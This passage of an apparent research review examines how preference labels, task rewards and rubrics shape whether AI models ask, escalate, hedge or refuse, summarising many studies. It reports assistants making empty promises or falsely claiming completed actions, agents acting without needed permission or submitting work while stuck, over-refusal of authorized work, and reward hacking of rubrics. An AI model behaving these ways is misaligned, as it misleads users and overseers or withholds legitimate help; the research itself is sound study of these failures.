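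To separate a model's caution from its opinion of its own ability, the researchers told it how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. For instance, the prompt might state that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then plotted the model's escalation rate against this accuracy, fitted a straight line, and took the accuracy at which the line reached 50% as the model's implicit threshold. Under the cost rule given earlier, a threshold of $\tau$ is best when an error costs $1/(1-\tau)$ times as much as the person's labor, so each threshold implies a relative cost of errors.

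| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, relative to asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right, which no cost of error could justify. The other thresholds aren't mistakes in themselves, because the basic prompt didn't mention costs. They do show that models from one company can have opposite habits. The thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points, and a model's size doesn't predict whether it tends to escalate or to decide for itself.

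Some prompts stated that an error cost four times as much as escalating, so the model should have escalated whenever it was less than 75% likely to be right. With this statement, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. The statement barely helped Qwen3.5-9B until the model could reason at length, which brought its share to 79%. A model's tendency to escalate or not is therefore at least partly a default that instructions can change.

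These results are hard to reconcile with a uniform refusal to escalate. Preference training could still have made every model somewhat less willing to escalate, and the results can't rule this out because the researchers tested only finished models. The models are also fairly small or old, and predicting a loan decision is much simpler than repairing software.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

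An assistant that can't carry out a request can admit this or pretend to have dealt with it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A chatbot without a scheduler can't do this, because it runs only when the user writes to it. If it agrees, the user may miss the rent payment. A false hand-off can do similar harm. If an assistant says "A colleague will call you back" but has no way to contact a colleague, the user is left waiting for a call that nobody has arranged.

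Five models received 293 requests of this kind. The table shows the results when the models had no tools and the prompt didn't mention what they could do after the conversation.

| | Four open models (8–14 billion parameters) | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, or told the user how to arrange it themselves | 41.2% | 81.6% |
| Made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have done it | 45.9% | 4.4% |

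GPT-6.1 Sol deferred in more than 80% of its replies, which would be surprising if training had taught every model to avoid deferring. The comparison is weakened by the fact that GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and too often labeled them empty promises. Even after allowing for these errors, Tang and colleagues estimate that the open models' failure rate was at least 31.5%.

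None of the requests in that test could be carried out without tools, so a model that declined everything would have looked perfect. When the models had a scheduler, the open models declined 7% of the requests they could have carried out, and Qwen3.5 9B declined 15%. GPT-6.1 Sol declined none, although it often asked a question before setting anything up. It had apparently learned to distinguish requests it could carry out from those it couldn't.

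Most of these deferrals are closer to abstentions than to escalations, because the model usually handed the job back to the user. In one version, the agent could open a support ticket or escalate to a human team. When the open models promised human help that required a tool call, they failed to make the call only 2.3% of the time. That is encouraging, but in many of these requests the user had asked for a person, which makes escalating easier than when the model has to recognize the need itself.

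### Judging an action and carrying it out

Pochampally tested whether agents recognize when they need to stop and ask a person, using 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar matters. Three computer science students judged whether the agent in each scenario should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. A majority of the students wanted the agent to act in 69 scenarios and to hold back in 80, nearly always so that it could ask permission.

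Ten models then judged the same proposed actions. They chose to act in 20–59% of the scenarios where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19–29% of those where most students would have acted. For all but one model, acting too readily was the more common error. The balance evidently depends on the scenarios, since Pochampally also cites SteerBench-Work, another 2026 benchmark, which found that models wrongly held up authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

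Every model asked even less often when it had to do the work than when it was judging. In this second test, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and an option to ask the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most often, asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%.

This drop has several possible causes. The second test never mentioned permission and didn't show the model a proposed action, and an agent that chooses its own action may choose a safer one that needs no approval. Still, a developer who relied on the first test would have badly overestimated how often the agent checks with its user.

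When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it 97–100% of the time. Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, found a similar contrast in a much smaller experiment. Given 24 tasks that it couldn't complete as stated, a model went ahead with ten, but with only two when the prompt listed the options of answering, clarifying, requesting support and abstaining. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because the model had the correct labels in its context while it answered.

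### Coding agents in daily use

Most of the data on real use comes from coding agents. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic JS, a software vendor, Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

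By its own classification, Claude made 35% of these stops to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval before acting. Many of the stops were therefore not requests for missing facts. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but says it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Independent data from later in the year are less favorable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting it or reporting that something had failed.

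Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent asked so much less often than in Anthropic's data. Their users were early adopters working on public projects, and 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. The two studies may also count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' logs contain about 8,600 uses of a built-in tool for asking the user, or 3.8 for every 100 prompts. This is close to the lower figure of 3%, which may therefore leave out questions that Claude typed at the end of a reply.

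Users may object to a bug that no question would have prevented, or change their minds after seeing the result, so the objections don't show that Claude should have asked 15 times as often. The timing of interruptions is better evidence that people want a say. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish planning and start carrying out the plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Many users apparently wanted to change the plan before the agent edited their code.

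### What could make agents ask too little

None of these studies shows that preference labels make agents less willing to stop and ask a person, because none compared agents before and after preference training, or copies of an agent trained on different labels. Trinh and colleagues note that developers train for task completion and human preference, and that neither objective penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. This is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it. The evidence against preference labels comes mostly from chat, and even there the evidence about asking questions is limited.

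The students, however, wanted the agent to hold back more often than most of the models did, so training on labels like theirs would probably make those models ask more. But three students judging written scenarios may be more patient than people waiting for a job to finish. Raters who compare whole responses might also prefer a finished task to a question, just as they might prefer a soccer score to "Which sport?"

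Rewards for completing tasks are a strong alternative explanation for why agents don't stop to ask. If nobody in the training environment can reply, these rewards favor guessing over asking, just as right-or-wrong grading favors guessing over abstaining. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticize standard coding benchmarks for specifying everything in advance and giving a lucky guess the same score as a careful question.

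Models can learn to ask less even when their questions are answered. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out which object a user meant, which sometimes took two or three questions. In one reinforcement learning run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice dialogues. By the end of training, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more, yet its average reward was still 0.88. Models in other runs of the same method kept asking. A model trained with a second reinforcement learning method asked the right number of questions in 34% of the cases that needed three, compared with 67% for a model that had learned from examples.

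Automatic checkers can also penalize a justified stop. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, includes a task in which the user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to hire someone. GPT-6 Astra paused before sending the offer, as the user had asked, and the checker gave it 0 out of 1 because the offer was unfinished. The user, who still wanted to hire the person, rated the agent 2 out of 5. Using either score as a reward would have discouraged the agent from respecting the user's condition.

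The same benchmark shows why rewarding completion might not teach an agent to ask. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question per task, it took 19% to 51% more steps, depending on the kind of task, and didn't clearly complete more of the work on any kind. Compulsory questions are often useless, so this doesn't show that well-chosen questions have no value.

To decide well when to ask, an agent must know what it is missing, and agents are often poor at this. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a trained agent asked in 76% of the cases where the researchers had hidden a detail such as a booking number, and nearly all of those gaps closed. But those gaps accounted for only about one point of a 12.7-point loss in success. The paper concludes that the agent asked enough questions but didn't know which requirement of the task was still open. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents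 Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that models trained to ask better questions still tended to stop asking too soon when they could decide for themselves. *CONTRA* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that let a coding agent decide whether to ask.

In simulations by Shaikh, a model escalated to a person less often as more of its mistakes became confident ones, even though it needed more help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions they tested. Models may also lack information about their own situation. When Tang and colleagues added a few sentences telling the open models that they couldn't act between messages, failures fell from 46% to 25% without retraining.

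But poor self-knowledge can't fully explain whether agents escalate. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its own accuracy, at 97%, yet was one of the two models most inclined to escalate. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. In such cases, the agent has the information it needs to escalate but doesn't reliably act on it.

The near-perfect results with written policies suggest that agents' habit of not involving people is a default that instructions can override. Preference training or rewards for completing tasks could have set that default. Trinh and colleagues found that rewarding useful questions made a smaller model better at asking, so training can change the default, but their result doesn't show which kind of training produced it.

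## Fixes that change how labels are collected

If raters reject clarifying questions because they never see what follows, showing them the rest of the conversation should produce labels that favor useful questions, and a model trained on those labels should ask more useful questions. Each fix of this kind therefore also tests what caused the problem. But new labels could teach a model to ask even if the old ones had never discouraged it, so the best evidence comes from studies that also train a copy of the same model on ordinary labels.

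### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

In their work on clarifying questions, Zhang and colleagues replaced one-turn labels with what they call double-turn preferences. The method has six steps:

1. Take a request for which human annotators found one or more acceptable answers, and create a simulated user for each answer.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
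3. Have another model play each user and reply to each question.
4. Generate a final answer from the request, the question and the reply.
5. Score each question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and the direct answer by the share of users it satisfies.
6. Label the higher-scoring response as preferred. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

If there are $k$ users, and user $i$ wants $y_i$ and receives $\hat{y}_i$, the score is

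$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

When two users want different answers, a direct answer can score at most 0.5, while a good question can score 1. When there is only one acceptable answer and the model knows it, both responses can score 1, and the tie-break trains the model not to ask.

The tie-break penalizes asking only slightly, because a question wins if it satisfies even one more simulated user than a direct answer does. The method also assigns one simulated user to each answer, however few people want that answer. If 95% of people who ask about football mean soccer, the direct answer still scores only 0.5. Under the rule given earlier, a question that prevents a harmless mistake 5% of the time is worth asking only if the extra turn takes away less than 5% of the value of a right answer. Developers could correct this by giving more weight to the more common meanings.

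Zhang and colleagues trained three small models with DPO on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. For comparison, they had an existing reward model, Starling, label the same pairs of clarifying questions. Starling was trained on 3.8 million one-turn preferences. The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. F1 measures how well a system's answers match the answers its users wanted, and 100 is perfect.

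| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on Starling's labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat the standard one-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But the models in the last three rows always ask a question, so the comparison only measures how well they choose which question to ask. It shows that one-turn labels are poor at identifying useful questions, but not that they stop models from asking.

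Other versions of the models could choose between asking and answering. Preference training on double-turn labels raised the share of cases in which they asked from 12%, 40% and 43% to 56%, 57% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues didn't train matching copies on one-turn labels, so the experiment can't show whether those labels would have made the models ask less.

The models became only slightly better at deciding when to ask. The researchers counted a direct answer as the correct choice if the question was unambiguous and the model's answer was right. The Llama 2 model chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best existing method. Asking equally often but at random would have given 55.4%. The trained model agreed with people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% for random choices. It had learned to ask when asking helped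 it reach the expected answer, which wasn't always when people found the question ambiguous.

The simulated users probably make clarifying questions look more useful than they are. GPT-4 played the users in the test, and it could see the answer each user was supposed to be looking for. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still give clues. A real user who wants to know who sang a song can't give such clues, because they don't know the singer. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one answer, where there was no ambiguity to resolve. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that asking helps models find right answers in general, but clues from the simulated users could also explain some of the gain.

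### Rewards that look several turns ahead

Many tasks need more than one question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate several possible continuations of a conversation after each response and reward the response by how well they turn out on average. Each conversation's reward is

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length}, 1) + \text{AI judge's rating}$$

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the length penalty. A question therefore adds to the penalty, but it can make up for this by improving the final result or shortening the rest of the conversation.

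In one example, changing the reward reversed the label. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplied code with extra steps that the user didn't want, and the other asked about the user's requirements. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the code, although it was wrong. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the question. This is the effect the labelling explanation predicts, but the example is a single pair and used an AI judge instead of a human rater.

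Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three simulated tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. They report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline, which was usually the same model instructed to ask questions. In mathematics, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The 46.3% gain they report in interactivity is less informative because the training reward included an AI judge's rating of much the same trait.

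The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a different set of questions, where the researchers knew which were ambiguous. It did so on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. It had become better at telling them apart, but most real requests may be clear. If 100 of 1,000 requests were ambiguous, it would ask 53 useful questions and 249 needless ones, compared with 16 and 86 for the original model.

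In a study with 201 participants, people still preferred it for writing. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than with the version that was only instructed to ask, which one participant said had repeated the same questions. However, everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could stop after a quick, adequate answer. This made asking a question less of a drawback than it would be in ordinary use.

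Training on questions can also go too far. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewarded questions that made an ideal, personalized answer more likely. After two rounds of training, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. But the training data also had to include final answers, because a model trained only on questions may lose the ability to answer.

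### Feedback after the outcome

A rater may approve of an answer at the end of a conversation and regret it a week later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate feedback rewards a model for raising people's hopes, because people rate the outcome they expect. Their method, hindsight simulation, simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next before collecting a rating. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but it must be independent of what the assistant said so that the assistant can't improve its rating by making false promises.

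The experiment used a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, which the customer had to ask about. For some products, a feature such as screen resolution was listed as "not specified", so an honest assistant would sometimes have to say it didn't know. A large language model played both the customer and the rater during training. One copy of Llama 3 8B was trained on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight.

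The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two assistants. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirements, rated the assistant again, and could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
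| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. Immediate ratings, however carefully collected, would not have revealed the difference.

Buying a suitable product at the lowest available price scored 1, buying an unsuitable one scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. An assistant that talked everybody out of buying would have scored 0, so the hindsight model hadn't merely learned to discourage people. The feedback could still encourage too much caution, because people who bought nothing learned nothing more, and those the assistant had talked out of a good purchase wouldn't have known to complain.

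This experiment is mostly about false claims, but it also measured refusals on a privacy test unrelated to shopping. The original model refused 62% of the time. That rate fell to 58% after training on immediate ratings and rose to 71% after training on hindsight ratings. Both trained versions started from the same model, so the timing of the feedback probably explains much of the difference. However, a language model gave the ratings, and human raters might have produced a smaller or larger gap.

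### When the developer overrules the raters

Raters on Arena usually voted against refusals, even correct ones, and more information probably wouldn't have changed their minds. Movva and colleagues changed the labels instead. They found the pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model on the result.

On the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2, the reward model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random choice would have scored 25%, so training on the original labels had made the model prefer unsafe responses. Its scores on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

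This is the cleanest test in this group because the responses and the starting model were the same and only some labels differed. The labels must therefore have caused much of the reward model's bias against refusing. The test doesn't show how a chat model trained on the corrected scores would behave. A safety score can also rise because a reward model now gives higher scores to refusals of every kind. Many of the refusals on Arena were responses to harmless requests, so a developer should check that the corrected model still penalizes those.

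Flipping the labels also changed the ranking of chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer that competes for Arena votes therefore loses rating points for correct refusals, whether or not it trains on the votes.

Relabelling replaces the raters' choices with the developer's. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether this is legitimate depends on what the raters were supposed to contribute. If their job is to apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge, which Coyne calls extension, the developer can correct them freely. OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT this way, and preferred annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. If raters supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, the developer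 needs a good reason to set it aside. If they have authority, as a representative sample of the public might, the developer should accept even decisions it dislikes.

The case for overruling Arena voters is strong when a refusal protects someone else, because the people who might be harmed have no vote. Arena's voters are also volunteers, so they are unlikely to represent the public.

The objection to this fix is that a few employees would decide what millions of people may ask. Coyne warns that treating raters as an extension of the developer risks elitism and paternalism. The objection is most serious for political questions, such as Coyne's example of whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne thinks the public should have binding input on such choices, even where the facts are clear. A developer who reversed every rater's vote against a refusal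 would be making these choices alone.

Coyne also sees an advantage in the developer making the decision, because responsibility for any harm then stays with the developer. That advantage disappears if the developer edits the labels and then presents the model's behavior as what people chose. Relabelling is therefore easiest to defend when the developer limits it to requests that could harm others and publishes the rule it used.

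### Criteria written by physicians

Another option is to ask experts what a good response should contain. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, has 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states that AI companies now use HealthBench as the core of the health testing they report. Researchers also use criteria like these as training rewards.

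The criteria can reward a warning without letting it replace an answer. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of the rubric for responding to someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it doesn't advise the person to seek professional help if certain symptoms appear or get worse. If these were the only criteria, full advice with the warning would earn 15 points, the same advice without it would earn 10, and the warning alone would earn none. Bare refusals also score badly. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 mental health conversations that Flathers and colleagues selected from HealthBench, and its scores on those 10 were around zero or less.

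Physicians can also specify which kind of deferring response a case needs, which a label can't show if it records only which response won. *ClinAlign* (2026), which trains models on rubrics that physicians have edited, separates three situations: the conversation already contains enough information, a question could supply what is missing, or the patient needs an examination or test in person. For the parent asking about paracetamol, the matching responses are giving the dose, asking the girl's age and sending her to a clinician.

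HealthBench's emergency conversations have a similar structure. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 139 that most physicians considered emergencies, 134 that most did not, and 180 where it depended on missing details. In the last group, HealthBench lets a model either ask for the crucial details or explain when the person would need emergency care. A model that always or never sent people to the emergency room would therefore fail in many cases.

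Training on such criteria can produce referrals that a model would otherwise omit. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) compares a small Qwen model before and after rubric training. In one case, a woman reported severe daily mood swings a month after giving birth. The original model reassured her, while the trained one also checked for signs of danger and advised her to contact a physician. This is the closest any of these fixes comes to a hand-off, though the woman would still have to contact the physician herself. It is also a single case, chosen to illustrate an improvement. To show that physicians' criteria work better than ordinary raters' choices, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on each.

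Rubrics have weaknesses too. About three quarters of HealthBench's criteria reward a response for including something, so a model could earn points by adding the same warnings to every reply. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained with rubrics exploited them, though less on HealthBench than on the study's own rubrics, which relied even more on rewarding what a response includes.

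Experts may also find it harder to say when a model should ask a question or express doubt than when it should refer someone to emergency care. *JADE* (2026), an automatic grading method for professional work, had its best results on HealthBench's emergency referrals and mixed results on hedging and asking for context. The paper attributes the mixed results to the subjective judgment involved. Cost is a smaller obstacle. *Health-SCORE* (2026) turned recurring criteria into a reusable set, and models trained on it did about as well as models trained on rubrics that people had written for each conversation.

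### Teaching raters what to look for

Developers could keep ordinary raters and give them better instructions. InstructGPT's annotators were told to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. The instruction also doesn't explain how to rate a hedge, which may make a response more truthful but less helpful.

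*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives more specific instructions, using a labelling template to rate whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. The highest rating goes to responses that are correct and confident, and to those that contain minor mistakes but identify precisely where they might be wrong. Correct answers that sound unsure are rated lower. These instructions reward hedges that point to likely errors without rewarding hedging in general, but raters can follow them only if they know which answers are right.

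Training can change how people judge, at least in simple settings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes in a delivery game. They randomly assigned people to learn one of two rules or neither. The first rule counted only the points the vehicle earned along the route, while the second also counted how well placed the vehicle was at the end. A clarifying question would do badly under the first rule because it delivers nothing itself, but well under the second because it improves what the assistant can do next.

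With ten people in each group, both kinds of training brought choices significantly closer to the rule taught. When new participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, training still had an effect for the rule about points earned, but not for the rule based on looking ahead. The researchers suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game had tired people out. Rewording the question on the screen took much less effort and also shifted people's choices, but the effect was significant only for some rules and settings.

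A delivery game is very different from a chat, and Coyne lists the effect of instructions on annotators among the questions that still need study. But if people find it tiring to work out where a route leads on a small map, it will probably be at least as hard for them to imagine how a stranger's conversation would continue after "How old is she?" Showing raters the rest of the conversation, as the double-turn method does with simulated users, would spare them that effort.

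## Fixes that change the reward

If a reward model works well except that it penalizes hedging, a developer can fix the problem without collecting new labels. The developer can correct the model's scores, or write a separate reward that assigns values to useful questions, needless questions and wrong answers. Either way, the reward has to distinguish warranted from unwarranted deferring, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get the information to do that.

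### Matching confidence to quality

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor high confidence scores whether the response is good or bad. They propose two corrections, neither of which requires knowing the right answers.

PPO-M retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. It starts from ordinary preference pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. As in their test of existing reward models, the researchers add a high confidence score $h$ to one copy of each response and a low score $l$ to another. They then minimize

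$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c, h) - r(y_c, l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_r, l) - r(y_r, h)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, so this is the usual training loss applied to two artificial comparisons. The chosen response should get a higher reward with high confidence than with low, and the rejected response should get a higher reward with low confidence. Each comparison uses the same response at two confidence levels, so it teaches the reward model how much confidence a response deserves, but not directly which response is better. After retraining, the reward model gave rejected responses higher rewards when their confidence was low, and it ranked responses without confidence scores about as well as before.

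PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. Some prompts tell the model to end its response with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The method removes that score, rescales it to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and has the reward model judge the bare response. If the bare response gets $\hat{r}$ and the running average of recent rewards is $\bar{r}$, the final reward is

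$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 2 ends up with a reward of 2.8 if the model claimed a confidence of 9, and 1.4 if it claimed a confidence of 2. A response that scores 0 ends up with −0.8 at a confidence of 9 and 0.6 at a confidence of 2, so the model gets a higher reward for claiming low confidence when its response is poor.

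Leng and colleagues measured the results by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 30 points. The table shows the errors for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written working.

| Questions | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
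|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both methods beat ordinary PPO on all six sets, and accuracy changed by less than three points. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the remaining gaps between confidence and accuracy are mostly large. On the mathematics questions, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time, while its stated confidence was roughly 90%.

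Ordinary PPO reduced Llama's calibration error on four of these six datasets, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harming calibration. PPO also raised accuracy on those four, and a model that always sounds sure becomes better calibrated when it is right more often.

A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence scores are useless. If it is right 89% of the time and always claims 89% confidence, its error is zero, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Applying PPO-M to Mistral 7B produced something close to this. The model's error on the science questions fell from 9.7 points to 1.1, but the probability that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 55% to 51%, where random scores would give 50%. On the same questions, a version of the method for DPO raised the error slightly, from 8.5 points to 9.7, but it also raised that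 probability from 58% to 72%, which makes it more useful for deciding which answers to check.

Both methods use a proxy for correctness. PPO-M treats a rejected response as one that deserves low confidence, although raters may have rejected a correct answer for its length or tone. Leng and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only pairs with a clear gap in quality. PPO-C treats a response as good if it scores above the average for other prompts. But preference labels determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could fit them perfectly and still score every response to that prompt above the average.

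PPO-C also has a weakness that a model could exploit. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the confidence score that earns the most reward is always 0 or 10, depending on whether the model's answer is likely to score above the average.

### Subtracting the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before producing a score, a reward model represents the whole text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers look for the part of this list that registers a hedge:

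1. Take several hundred questions and write each answer in a plain version and a version beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
2. Average the hidden states for the hedged versions and for the plain ones, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Scale the difference to length 1 and call it $p$, the hedging direction.
4. Whenever the reward model scores a new response, remove the part of its hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$.

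In symbols, the corrected hidden state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. The method is called null-space projection. If the last layer of the reward model is linear, as it usually is, this removes the average penalty for hedging on the original examples exactly. The average penalty is the last layer's response to the average difference between hedged and plain versions. That difference points along $p$, so nothing of it remains. What can survive is the variation around the average, such as a larger penalty for hedging a right answer than a wrong one, and this is the part worth keeping.

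On new questions, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points before the correction and by almost zero after it. Fein and colleagues also checked whether the corrected models favored hedges mainly where they had misjudged the answers. The table shows how often each model preferred the plain version of a right answer to the hedged one, averaged over the four sets of questions.

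| Reward model | Ranked the answers correctly: before | After | Ranked them wrongly: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97% | 68% | 92% | 48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99% | 63% | 91% | 39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 59% | 54% | 40% |

On average, every model now preferred plain answers when it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged ones when it had not. The two exceptions were on the mathematics questions, where Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B still preferred plain answers after ranking the answers wrongly.

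The correction also encourages some needless hedging. On answers that it recognized as right, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a needless hedge about a third of the time after the correction, up from almost never. A chat model trained on the corrected scores would have much more reason to hedge when unsure, but also some reason to hedge when sure. Hedging every answer still wouldn't be the best strategy, because the plain version usually scores higher when the reward model recognizes a right answer.

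General accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% on average. In the 257 cases where the correction changed a model's choice on that benchmark, an AI judge rated the newly favored response 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the response it replaced. The direction had come from a single phrase in short answers, so this shows that it also captures other expressions of doubt, but not that the doubt was justified.

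Applying the same projection to the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" gave mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had started with the best correlation. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confidence was partly justified, and the projection removed the justified part too. At half strength, that model's correlation stayed at 0.35, and at one and a half times full strength it vanished.

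Finding the hedging direction therefore requires only pairs of hedged and plain sentences, but choosing the right strength requires questions with known answers.

### How a correction can overshoot

Fixing a bias in a reward model can overcorrect it, as has happened with length. Developers curated the training data of newer reward models to remove the old preference for long responses, and some of these models now penalize length instead. In a test by Fein and colleagues, AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time when both were of ordinary length, but only 56% of the time when the right answer was long-winded. A reward model overcorrected for hedging would similarly prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plainly stated right one.

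Correcting one fault can also push a model into another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They ran each version four times. The heaviest penalty subtracted 8 points for every 100 tokens.

| | No length penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
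| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Right answers on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty worked as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. A developer who checked only those two results would have considered it a success. But the model had become more confident and more often wrong, and its confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, presumably because hedges add words.

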